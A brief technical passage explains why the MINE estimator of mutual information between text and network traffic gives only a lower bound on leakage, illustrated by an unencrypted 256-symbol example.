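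Some evaluations estimate the mutual information between the text and the traffic, which is zero only if the traffic reveals nothing about the text. A popular estimator, MINE, trains a network T to distinguish real pairs of text and traffic from random pairs. It gives only a lower bound on how much information leaks, so the true amount may be higher. Politis and Pappas give the example of a system that sends one of 256 symbols unencrypted. If T always outputs zero, the estimate is zero, although the traffic reveals all eight bits of the symbol.
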